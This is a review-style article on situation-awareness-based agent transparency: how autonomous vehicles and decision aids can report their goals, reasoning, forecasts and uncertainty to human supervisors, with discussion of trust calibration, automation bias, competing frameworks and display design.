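# Situation-awareness-based agent transparency: what autonomous systems should tell the people who supervise them

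## Supervising machines that act on their own

An agent is a machine or program that senses, plans and acts towards a goal with some independence. Agent transparency is the extent to which its interface lets a person tell what the agent's goal is, how well it is performing, what it will do next and why. The topic belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Much of the research concerns uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and the people who supervise them are called operators.

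A laboratory task from Australia simulates this job on a small scale. The operator sees an aerial photograph of a coastline with two uncrewed vehicles, each joined by a line to an area that one of them must search. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, with the other as Plan B. The operator has 30 seconds to accept Plan A or switch to Plan B. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) gave each student 150 of these missions.

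The better vehicle depends on travel time, fuel use and how easily a third party could discover it. Percentages on the screen show how much each quality counts. A mission with a split of 80, 10 and 10 is easy because one quality nearly decides the choice, while 40, 40 and 20 is harder. Symbols along the routes mark conditions, such as rain, that raise or lower a vehicle's scores. The Recommender uses the same inputs and picks the right vehicle on 80% of missions. On the rest, it omits a condition, gets the size of an effect wrong, or both. It also makes such errors on a tenth of the missions where its advice is right, but those errors are too small to change the answer, so finding a mistake is not enough reason to reject the plan.

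An operator who redoes the whole calculation gets little from the aid, and one who always takes Plan A will be wrong on one mission in five. Operators would benefit from a way to check the advice with less work than it takes to find the answer from scratch.

### From controlling to supervising

This work is generally called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. A computer between the person and the process reads the sensors, drives the machinery and corrects the result by itself, while the person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. The report's examples include power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems.

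Sheridan's short essay *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. The student at the Recommender's screen has only the last four, because somebody else has done the planning and programming. The student learns from the feedback after each mission.

Better automation makes the routine part of this job easier but can make the rest harder. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of what is going on and less likely to be able to take over when needed, a problem Endsley calls the automation conundrum. Endsley's slides *Situation awareness and the future of automation* list several ways operators drop "out of the loop": their vigilance fades,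 the automation changes or removes feedback they used to get, and they process information passively because they are no longer doing the task. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting pattern of work as long routine watching, during which attention drifts, followed by an abrupt jump in demand when the operator must act quickly.

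People may go on trusting automation when they should not. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, illustrates this with a standard example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before it ran aground.

The conundrum is fairly mild in laboratory studies because the automation fails often. A Recommender that fails on one mission in five gives its operators regular practice at catching failures, whereas a navigation system that fails once in several years gives them almost none. Experimenters have a statistical reason to make failures frequent. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, made their version of the aid correct 75% of the time partly so that there would be enough wrong advice to analyse.

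### Situation awareness

What the operator loses during a long quiet watch is situation awareness, or "knowing what is going on". The idea came out of aviation research. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, found 2,860 empirical studies of it, with driving and medicine now ahead of aviation. Most of this work starts from Endsley's definition, which has three levels:

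1. Perception: the operator notices the relevant elements of the situation. In the search task, this means seeing the rain symbol on the map.
2. Comprehension: the operator grasps what those elements mean together. The rain lies on the first vehicle's route and will slow it down.
3. Projection: the operator forecasts what will happen next. The first vehicle will now reach the search area after the second.

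Each level depends on the one below it. An operator who misses the rain symbol will forecast the wrong arrival time, even if the rest of their reasoning is sound. Some researchers also describe machines as having situation awareness, but in research on agent transparency the term normally refers to the operator's.

Endsley's levels describe what a person needs to know about a situation. The situation-awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model adapts them into three levels of information that an agent should report about itself. Chen, Procci and colleagues set out the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014).

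### Trust and reliance

An operator who cannot check everything has to decide how far to trust the agent. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other writers had defined it as a willingness to act, or as the state of being at risk, and Lee and See thought these definitions confused different concepts. To separate them, they used a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs about the agent shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. A pilot may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because engaging it would take too long. Counting how often operators follow advice is therefore a poor way to measure trust.

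Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the agent can do. Trust that exceeds the agent's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add two more properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well trust tracks differences in capability. An operator's trust has poor resolution if they trust an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time. Specificity is whether trust applies to particular parts of the system. An operator might rely on the Recommender's fuel figures but doubt its handling of weather.

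If the goal is calibrated trust, more trust is not always better. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who can see that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. A study that finds only that a new display raised trust does not show whether the added trust was warranted.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley supplied the usual terms for poor reliance on automation. Misuse is overreliance, and disuse is neglect or underuse. They also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how the people around it will then perform.

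Disuse often begins with false alarms, partly because even an accurate alarm can be wrong most of the times it sounds if faults are rare. In an invented example, a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and the alarm catches every fault but also sounds on 1% of the healthy checks. Over 1,000 checks it will sound about eleven times, and ten of those alarms will be false. An alarm that the designer sees as having a 1% error rate is therefore wrong nearly every time the operator hears it, and the operator learns to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley complain that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the fault is.

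In experiments where an agent gives advice, misuse means, more narrowly, accepting wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Chen and colleagues matched the possible outcomes to terms from signal detection theory, which describes how well people tell a signal from noise.

| Agent's advice | Operator's response | Usual name | Signal detection term | Trust, according to Chen and colleagues |
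|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | Proper use | Hit | Calibrated |
| Correct | Overrides | Disuse | Miss | Distrust |
| Wrong | Accepts | Misuse | False alarm | Overtrust |
| Wrong | Overrides and corrects | Correct rejection | Correct rejection | Calibrated |
| Wrong | Overrides, but chooses badly | Error | Error | Error |

A single decision is not enough evidence for the last column. Under Lee and See's distinction, an operator who runs out of time may accept a wrong plan without trusting it much. An operator with perfectly calibrated trust in an aid that is right 80% of the time will also accept some bad advice if there is no way to tell which advice is wrong.

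### Complacency and automation bias

Misuse has two well-known psychological explanations. The first is complacency, in which operators don't monitor the automation closely enough. The second is automation bias, in which operators making a decision rely on the aid's output instead of searching for information themselves. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, where operators overlook a problem because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they follow the aid despite signs that it is wrong.

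Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects both experts and novices, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These conclusions may be a little too bleak as practical guidance. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that organisations can reduce the bias, though mishaps remain possible, especially when people are under stress.

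If telling people to pay attention does not reliably work, changing the display is an obvious next step. An operator who has stopped checking the agent's advice because checking is slow might start again if the display made it quick. But automation bias could undermine this remedy too, since an operator who accepts advice without examining the map can just as easily accept it without examining the agent's reasons.

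### Two meanings of transparency

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this field, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". In the first sense, a machine is transparent when its user no longer notices it. For example, a remote-controlled robot with almost no delay, good feedback and an immersive display lets the operator handle distant objects as if they were within reach. In the second sense, which is the one meant by agent transparency, the interface makes the machine more noticeable by showing what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. A smooth, unobtrusive autopilot might be very transparent in the first sense and still leave its pilot with no idea what it is about to do.

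The Australian task has a display of the second kind. The fuller version of the screen adds a bar chart for each quality, with a symbol on the bar for every condition the Recommender included in its calculation. If there is rain on a vehicle's route but no rain symbol on the travel time bar, the operator can see, without redoing the calculation, that rain was left out.

All this gives the operator more to read, so Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise. Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that it could also fall, because the operator no longer has to work out or remember what the screen now shows. Which effect is larger probably depends a good deal on the display's design.

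### How experimenters measure the effects

Measuring accuracy requires both the hit rate, which is the share of correct advice that operators accept, and the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that they reject. If an aid is right 80% of the time, an operator who accepts all its advice will choose correctly on 80% of missions, with a hit rate of 100% and a correct rejection rate of zero. Researchers therefore also calculate how well operators tell good advice from bad and, separately, how strongly they tend to agree with the aid. Decision time is how long the operator takes to choose. In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues measured it only for correct decisions, which keeps quick wrong answers from making a display look better than it is.

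The most common tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance from 0 to 100. In the full version, they also see each of the fifteen possible pairs of these scales and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. To get the final score, researchers multiply each rating by the number of times the operator picked that scale, add the results and divide by fifteen.

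Trust questionnaires ask operators how far they agree with statements such as "I believe the Recommender is a competent performer". The answers measure operators' trust, but researchers must compare them with the agent's actual reliability to tell whether that trust is well calibrated. Eye tracking records where operators look and for how long. Researchers usually interpret longer fixations as a sign of more mental processing, although a confusing display could also cause them.

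Situation awareness is the hardest of these to measure. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation partway through and ask operators questions with checkable answers, such as where a vehicle is or what it will do next. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate the demand on their attention, the attention they had to spare and their understanding after the task is over. SART is easier to use because it doesn't interrupt the task, but it measures what people think they knew. The two techniques can give different results for the same display. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an experiment in which transparency improved SAGAT scores and left SART scores unchanged, and suggest that SART may be closer to a measure of confidence.

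SART ratings also overlap with workload ratings. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings from licensed control room operators in which SART's two attention scales grouped with the mental demand, time pressure and effort scales of the NASA-TLX, while its understanding scale did not. This overlap affects their own experiment, in which 18 people watched for hazards around a simulated car and a simulated drone. Hazards could come from eight positions around the car, all on one plane, and from fourteen around the drone, spread over three altitudes. The trials were too short to freeze for questions, so they used SART. Monitoring the drone produced lower situation awareness and higher workload, and workload rose with SART's demand scale throughout. Some of that link is expected because the two questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. The drop in rated understanding is better evidence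 that people understood the drone's surroundings less well, though it is still a self-rating.

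## The three levels of information an agent should report

Chen and colleagues define agent transparency as a quality of the interface, so the same planning software can be transparent with one display and opaque with another. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, uses the term for the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and why. The definitions differ when, for example, operators never look at a panel showing the agent's reasons. Bhaskara's definition implies that the agent was not transparent to them, while under Chen and colleagues' definition the interface may have been transparent without helping them. The five studies that Bhaskara reviews follow the interface definition in practice, since the experimenters varied the display and measured the effect on the person using it.

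### The ideas behind the model

The SAT model bases its three levels on Endsley's levels of situation awareness, but narrows them from the whole situation to the agent's task, logic and predicted outcomes.

A second source is the belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff developed to describe how a rational software agent behaves. Beliefs are the information the agent has about the world, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. As Bhaskara explains, the agent updates its beliefs from its sensors, messages and its own inferences, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. It can make a mistake at any of these steps. A drone might search the wrong bay because it has an outdated position for a missing boat, or because it has put saving fuel ahead of finding the boat. An operator who sees only the drone's route can't tell which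 fault caused the mistake.

The third source is Lee and See's account of trust in automation, which they base on purpose, process and performance. Purpose is what the designers built the system to do, process is how it works and whether that suits the task, and performance is how reliably it does the job. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an uncrewed vehicle that looks for threats along a route. The operator should know this purpose, whether the vehicle's algorithm identifies threats or only watches an area, and that the vehicle tends to be unreliable on certain terrain. Lee later proposed that displays show all three, along with their history, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm the operator.

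### What belongs at each level

The 2014 report gives an example in which an agent rejects the vehicle closest to a target because that vehicle can't do the job. The example comes from a display design by Kilgore and Voshell. The table presents a similar case with invented details. A boat is missing in fog, and a planning agent proposes sending Drone B even though Drone A is closer.

| Level | What the agent reports | In the example |
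|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals, intentions, progress and proposed actions | The goal is to find the boat. Drone B should fly to the search area along the coast. It has 70% of its fuel. |
| 2 | Its reasoning, and the constraints and affordances it took into account | Fog covers the area, so the search needs a thermal camera. Drone A has only a daylight camera. |
| 3 | Its projections, including likely consequences and the chance of success or failure | Drone B will arrive in 11 minutes and has an 80% chance of finding the boat. Drone A would arrive in 4 minutes and has a 15% chance. |
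| 3, uncertainty | How unsure those projections are | The wind report is two hours old, so Drone B could take anywhere from 10 to 16 minutes. The forecast assumes that the boat has not drifted out of the area. |

An affordance is a feature of the situation that helps the agent, such as a clear line of sight. Level 2 also covers resource limits, the feasibility and risks of a plan, and the trade-offs between alternatives.

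With Level 1 alone, the operator sees a distant drone setting off while a closer one, Drone A, sits idle, and might well send Drone A instead. Level 2 shows that Drone A lacks a thermal camera, which explains the choice and gives the operator a claim to check. If a ground crew fitted the camera this morning and nobody updated the planner's records, an operator who knows this can see from the Level 2 display that the plan rests on a false premise. The Level 1 display would not reveal the error. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a later article on the model, makes a similar point about constraints. An agent may plan around three constraints, and an operator who has intelligence reports that the agent lacks may tell it to ignore one.

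Level 3 instead helps the operator judge whether the plan is good enough. Eleven minutes may be fine for a boat with engine trouble, but if people are in cold water it may be too long, and the operator might send both drones. The uncertainty information matters most when a decision is close. If rescuers must know within 15 minutes whether to launch a lifeboat, an estimate of 11 minutes is less reassuring when the range is 10 to 16.

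### Levels that need not build on one another

Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels do not each depend on the one below, according to Chen and colleagues. They describe the levels as different aspects of transparency, not all of which may be necessary. When time is short, the agent's proposed action (Level 1) and its projected outcome (Level 3) may be enough for an informed decision.

This is possible because the agent has already made the forecast, so the operator only has to read it. In the example, an operator with only a few seconds can compare 80% in 11 minutes with 15% in 4 minutes and approve Drone B without learning anything about cameras. This works best when the display also gives the projection for the rejected option, since "80% for Drone B" alone doesn't show that Drone A would be worse. But if the planner's records are wrong about the camera, the 15% is wrong too, and the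 operator has no way to notice without Level 2.

The 2018 article calls the three levels independent, which is true of the display because a designer can include or omit each one. But the information itself is connected, since a change in the agent's reasoning changes its projections. The same article includes these connections in a later, dynamic version of the model.

Experimenters have rarely tested displays that combine Levels 1 and 3 without Level 2. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reviews squad robot and mission planning studies, and none of them does this. Their displays show Level 1, then Levels 1 and 2, then all three, sometimes with uncertainty as a fourth step. Any benefit these studies find from adding Level 3 is therefore a benefit to people who already have the agent's reasons, and it might be larger or smaller for people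 who don't.

### From transparency to the decision to use the agent

In Chen and colleagues' table of usage decisions, sending Drone A instead of Drone B counts as disuse if the planner is right, and as a correct rejection if Drone A does have a thermal camera.

The table's last outcome, in which the operator overrides a wrong plan but replaces it badly, requires at least three drones. An experiment that offers only Plan A and Plan B, one of which is always right, can't produce this error, because rejecting the wrong plan selects the right one. Results from such tasks may therefore slightly overstate how well operators perform. On a real mission, a bad plan usually has many possible replacements, and most of them may also be bad.

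The table also labels each outcome by compliance, a term that alarm researchers pair with reliance. To them, an operator complies by acting when an alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by taking no precautions while it is silent. Many agents give advice without sounding alarms, so Chen and colleagues adapt the terms. They use compliance to mean following the agent's suggestion, while reliance depends on how many sources the operator consults, and is high when the operator consults only the agent. An operator can therefore have high reliance but low compliance, for example by looking only at the planner's screen and still rejecting most of its plans. This meaning of reliance is narrower than Lee and See's, for whom reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust.

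Chen and colleagues expect transparency to improve performance by giving operators the information they need to calibrate their trust in the agent and so decide appropriately when to use it. The camera case suggests that transparency can also improve performance without changing trust. The operator who spots the outdated record rejects one plan because of one visible error, and may trust the planner in general as much as before. Calibrated trust alone would not have been enough for the operator to know which plan to reject.

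The chain also explains why the model does not predict that trust will rise. An operator who discovers that the planner routinely works from old wind reports, for example, should trust its arrival times less. The 2018 article claims, however, that revealing uncertainty can increase trust in a less reliable agent, because operators learn to trust its ability to recognise its own limits. The two claims are compatible if operators trust the planner's warnings more even as they trust its arrival times less. The added trust is justified only if the warnings are accurate, but an agent that misjudged its own uncertainty would gain it too.

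### Two other schemes

A year before the SAT model appeared, Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, proposed a broader list. It has four kinds of information that a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why people built the robot and the general principles it follows in dealing with them, such as whether and when it might override a human order.
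- The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. A rescue drone that hovers over one spot looks normal if the operator knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life, and faulty if it is supposed to be flying home.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. If an operator knows that a robot combines satellite images with ground sensors, and learns that someone has compromised the sensors, the operator can take more manual control.
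- The environment model covers its grasp of terrain, weather, threats and time limits. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire should report that its sensors work less well at that height.

Lyons adds two kinds of information about the human side. The teamwork model shows who is responsible for which task, and the human state model shows what the robot has detected about the operator's workload, emotions or fatigue.

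Lyons also treats training, alongside the interface, as a way to provide transparency. Training especially suits the intentional and analytical models, because a robot's purpose and methods change little from one mission to the next. An experienced operator may therefore need less information on the screen than a novice. Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, since a deep understanding of the robot could change how people see it and how much they rely on it. The SAT model mostly does not address the knowledge and experience operators already have.

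Coactive design begins with the work that people and machines do together. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, start from interdependence, the relationships that let the members of a team manage their dependence on one another. Some dependence is "hard", as when a robot cannot open a door and needs someone to do it. Some is "soft", as when a person could plan a route alone but the robot would do it faster. From these relationships they derive three requirements:

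- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the environment.
- Predictability means that each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does, through orders, suggestions or warnings.

To apply this, designers break a task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and abilities each step requires. They then use colours to rate each party's ability to perform the step or help with it. The ratings show where the parties might depend on one another, and designers use them to work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct. Johnson and colleagues say the aim is to have enough of all three, and that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

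The next table sorts items from the drone example into the three schemes. Some of the placements are open to argument.

| Item | SAT model (2014) | Lyons | Coactive design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers built the planner to find people quickly | No clear place, since Level 1 covers the current goal | Intentional model | Predictability |
| Drone B will fly along the coast | Level 1 | Task model | Observability |
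| Drone A has no thermal camera | Level 2 | Task model | Observability |
| The planner ranks drones by their chance of finding the boat | Level 2 | Analytical model | Predictability |
| Fog covers the search area | Level 1 or Level 2 | Environment model | Observability |
| Drone B will arrive in 11 minutes | Level 3 | No separate category | Predictability |
| The operator can make the planner drop the camera requirement | None | Teamwork model, in part | Directability |
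| The operator is busy with two other alerts | None | Human state model | Observability |

The SAT model is the only one of the three to give projected outcomes their own category, which helps an operator who has to judge a plan before it starts. Its main gap is control. Chen and colleagues do mention that an interface should support directability and a "what if" mode for comparing solutions, but the three levels cover only what the agent reports. An operator may understand that the camera requirement is mistaken and still have no way to remove it. The model's later version addresses this by making communication two-way.

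### Where one level ends and the next begins

All three schemes assume that operators should be able to see into the machine. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a study for the US nuclear industry, group them as "glass box" approaches. They consider the SAT model the most ambitious of its kind but criticise it heavily, mainly because designers do not apply its levels consistently. The same content appears at different levels in different interfaces, and sometimes at two levels in one interface, even among displays from the laboratory that created the model. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet verified the model by showing that interfaces implement it faithfully, and that this hampers attempts to validate its predictions.

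The ambiguity begins in the original 2014 report. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. They define uncertainty as part of Level 3, but in their design for a supply robot that travels with soldiers, the robot tells the operator what information it lacks at Level 2. For another system, they discuss the display of a lost radio link under Level 2, although it shows where the vehicle was going and where it will go once the link returns, which sounds more like Levels 1 and 3. Later writers have also shifted the boundaries. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review, puts the robot's limitations at Level 2, while the original report has them at Level 3.

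Experiments inherit these problems, and four cases support Skraaning and colleagues' complaint:

- In a study of the supply robot that *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes, the Level 1 display already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning. The Level 2 display then added the top "motivator" behind its actions, which is hard to tell apart from the first item.
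- The 2014 report treats the age of a weather report as a matter of reliability, at Level 3. In an experiment with an agent that recommends routes for a convoy, researchers at the same laboratory added the age of the agent's information as extra reasoning, which belongs at Level 2.
- In a mission planning study by Stowers and colleagues, the weight that the agent gave to factors such as time and fuel counted as reasoning, according to Bhaskara. Tatasciore and colleagues put the importance weightings for their Recommender in the low transparency display, which they equate broadly with Level 1.
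- In the study by Stowers and colleagues, Level 3 meant forecasts, and uncertainty was a separate condition. An earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues, with a similar task, had a single top condition for Level 3, and Bhaskara's description of what it added mentions only uncertainty.

One reply is that the content must vary with the task. Chen and colleagues offer the levels as a guide to what a display might need, and no single list could suit both a search drone and a reactor. The studies that van de Merwe and colleagues review support this. In one, people directing uncrewed aircraft from a helicopter saw symbols for the events that justified an intervention. In another, nuclear control room operators received spoken and visual reports of what the automation was doing. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) argues that content should also change within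 a task. Planning and highly uncertain phases call for higher-level information, while people who know a task well can often infer what an agent will do from Level 1 cues alone.

This reply explains why a reactor display and a drone display differ, but not why two teams with closely related vehicle-choice tasks put the same weightings at different levels. A better defence is to sort each item by whether it helps the operator understand what the agent is doing, why, or what will happen. The same quantity can then belong at all three levels. Drone B's current fuel is part of its state and a reason for choosing it, and the fuel it will have left on return is a forecast. Past performance can likewise be a reason for picking a drone or a basis for predicting that it will fail.

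Even with this test, the line between Levels 1 and 2 is blurred, because a goal is also a reason. "To find the boat" explains why Drone B is taking off, yet the model puts goals at Level 1. The weightings are also hard to place, since they state the mission's priorities and explain why the agent preferred one vehicle. This matters little to designers, because an operator who needs the weightings doesn't care which level they belong to. It is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to combine experiments. Level 3 in Stowers and colleagues' experiment gave operators different information from Level 3 in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, so an average of their effects would be hard to interpret.

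## Showing reasons, forecasts and uncertainty on a display

Designers have to make an agent's reports quick to read. Level 1 information is the easiest to draw because much of it can be shown on a map. FLEX-IT, a prototype interface for controlling uncrewed vehicles, draws each possible route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the plan. Figures such as fuel and engine speed are easier to interpret on a scale. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the remaining fuel as part of the full tank, and engine speed on a dial with a red zone at the top, so that operators don't have to remember the limits.

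A map can also explain some decisions, such as bending a route around a no-fly zone. But Kilgore and Voshell (2014) point out in *Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* that many reasons have no location. Standard military symbols show where a vehicle is and roughly what type it is, but not why a planner did not choose the closest one. To find out, the operator usually has to click on each vehicle in turn, read its speed and sensors in a pop-up window, and remember them while opening the next.

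Kilgore and Voshell's alternative shows this information on the icons. A larger icon means the vehicle can reach the target sooner, and a more opaque one means its sensors suit the task better. In the missing boat example, Drone A's icon would be large but faint, and Drone B's would be smaller but solid. People notice differences in size and colour before they consciously attend to an object, so the operator can compare a dozen vehicles without opening any windows.

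However, the icons show the planner's conclusions more clearly than its reasons. Drone A's faint icon makes it look unsuitable but shows nothing about a thermal camera, so the operator would have to open the drone's details to find the outdated record.

Kilgore and Voshell's fuel display keeps more of the detail. It shows a full tank as a block of squares. Green squares are the fuel that each leg of the flight will use, grey squares are the expected reserve, and a red line marks the minimum reserve that safety rules require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tank holds 20 squares, the planned flight uses 12, and the drone must land with at least 4. An extra task that needs 6 squares would leave only 2, so the display shows the plan crossing the red line. If the operator then raises the altitude on one leg and slows the drone on another, the fuel saved appears in the same block. Once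 the savings reach 2 squares, the operator can see, without doing any arithmetic, that the drone has enough fuel for the extra task.

### Ecological interface design

Both displays are examples of ecological interface design, a method that Rasmussen and Vicente developed for complex systems. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes how the method started in process control and later spread to many other fields, including vehicles. The name comes from a theory of vision in which animals directly perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. A walker, for example, can see without measuring that a gap is narrow enough to step over. Someone supervising a drone cannot see fuel limits or safety rules in this way, so the designer has to make them visible.

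Designers begin with an abstraction hierarchy, a model of the work that has goals at the top, physical equipment at the bottom, and links showing which parts serve which purposes. Finding a boat, for example, depends on time over the search area, which depends on fuel, which depends on altitude, engine speed and wind. Designers use these links to decide which information belongs together on the screen. Conventional interfaces often scatter this information over a map, a timeline and a status page.

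Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, compare two ways to show how far a drone can fly. One is a battery gauge, which leaves the operator to convert charge into distance. The other is an ellipse on the map that encloses the area the drone has enough power to fly in, and that narrows when the battery runs down or the headwind increases. The drone cannot fly a route that leaves the ellipse, so the operator can judge even routes that the agent never considered. A display that gives only the agent's reasons does not allow this. But the ellipse can be wrong if the model used to calculate it is wrong. If the designers forgot that cold weather weakens batteries, the ellipse will include areas that the drone cannot reach in the cold.

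The evidence for the general method is better than the evidence for Kilgore and Voshell's designs, which they had not yet formally evaluated when they published them. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019), a review for the US Army, cites a petrochemical display on which operators scored higher and diagnosed faults better than on the existing one. Comparisons of this kind test a whole redesign, so they can't show which feature helped. *ReachVox* (2025) tests a single feature, a virtual-reality drawing of the space a robot can reach. People planning the robot's movements reported less mental demand and effort with the drawing, though two participants found it confusing at first and another had to move the robot aside to see it.

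### Drawing a forecast

Level 3 displays need to show each plan's predicted results, ideally on a common scale. Cha and colleagues describe such a display from IMPACT, a prototype for supervising the uncrewed vehicles that guard a coastal base. It has four vertical scales, for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan appears as a circle on every scale, and a higher circle means a better expected result. The scales are arranged from most important on the left to least important on the right, and narrow in that order. An operator can see, for example, that Plan B is slower than Plan A but covers more ground, and that the agent gave speed more weight than coverage.

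Some forecasts are about side effects. On Kilgore and Voshell's timeline, each task has a time window in which a vehicle must complete it. Diverting one vehicle to a new target delays its original task but keeps it inside the window. Diverting a different vehicle pushes its task outside the window and disrupts a vehicle that was due to work with it. The two options might look equally good on a map of the new routes.

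Kilgore and Voshell also show what a vehicle will do after it loses radio contact. A conventional display marks only where and when the link failed, so the operator has to recall how that model of vehicle behaves. Some vehicles continue on course for a while, some hold their heading and altitude indefinitely, and others soon fly to an emergency landing site. Their ecological display draws the expected route, the vehicle's estimated progress along it, and the turn it will make if the link returns. The vehicle's position is a guess, but a sharp line on the map can easily make it look certain.

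### The 2014 advice on uncertainty

Chen and colleagues offer four principles for displaying uncertainty:

- Consider ranges or confidence limits in place of numerical probabilities, which people find confusing.
- Use graphics when operators need to judge relative uncertainty.
- In military settings, describe outcomes by the chance of success, not the chance of failure.
- Train users to interpret predictions, especially very high or very low probabilities.

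Training is needed because a large difference in risk can look small when shown as a percentage chance of success. For example, a rise from 95% to 99% cuts the expected failures in 100 missions from five to one, and raises the odds of success from 19:1 to 99:1.

The advice on framing comes from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss but prefer the safer option when they think about gains. Chen and colleagues add that people seem to process information about losses less effectively. But describing a plan by its chance of success replaces a bias towards gambling with a bias towards caution, which may also be wrong if the cautious plan is to wait while people are in cold water.

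A range is incomplete without the probability that the actual value will fall within it. "10 to 16 minutes" could mean that the drone arrives within those limits half the time or 99% of the time, and an operator deciding whether to launch a lifeboat needs to know which.

Chen and colleagues concede that the literature is "anything but clear" about the best format, and the studies they cite have mixed results. In one, people bet worse on basketball games when they assessed probabilities than when they used verbal cues. One group of researchers found that frequencies, such as "8 times in 10", improve reasoning, but another found that they do not eliminate the usual errors. Graphics made decisions more accurate in several experiments but not all, and did not reduce loss aversion. The most relevant evidence is an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues, in which colours and symbols showed the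 uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading. This worked better than giving the automation's probability estimate, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected path did not significantly improve accuracy.

Much of the other evidence concerns bets and probability puzzles, not supervising machines. The four principles are therefore reasonable starting points, but designers need to test them on each task.

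### Evidence since 2014

Cha and colleagues' review supports the preference for graphics, partly with studies that the 2014 report did not discuss. In an experiment by Finger and Bisantz, people judged whether icons represented something hostile or friendly. The hostile icon was a skull and crossbones and the friendly one a dove, and the image was more degraded when the classification was less certain. People did better with the degraded icons alone than with icons and probabilities together. In other studies, people made no better decisions with numbers than with words such as "likely", and sometimes made worse ones. Bisantz attributes this to people sorting uncertainty into a few categories anyway, which leaves them little use for a precise figure.

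In another experiment, operators had to identify possible threats in the air. Red circles showed uncertainty about position, and the thickness of a yellow line showed uncertainty in the sensor data. Operators who saw these markings needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification.

An agent may not need to show how uncertain it is. Cha and colleagues report that simply marking an outcome as uncertain was useful, especially with a reason, such as the unknown condition of the road near the east gate. The operator can act on that reason by calling the gate or choosing another road, whereas "70% confident" doesn't indicate what to check or change.

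Uncertainty information does not always help. It improved performance in IMPACT but brought no similar gain with the squad robot. Cha and colleagues attribute this to the robot's operators having to take in its status at a glance. Tatasciore and colleagues found that their fuller display helped people use advice more accurately, but labels showing the aid's confidence did not.

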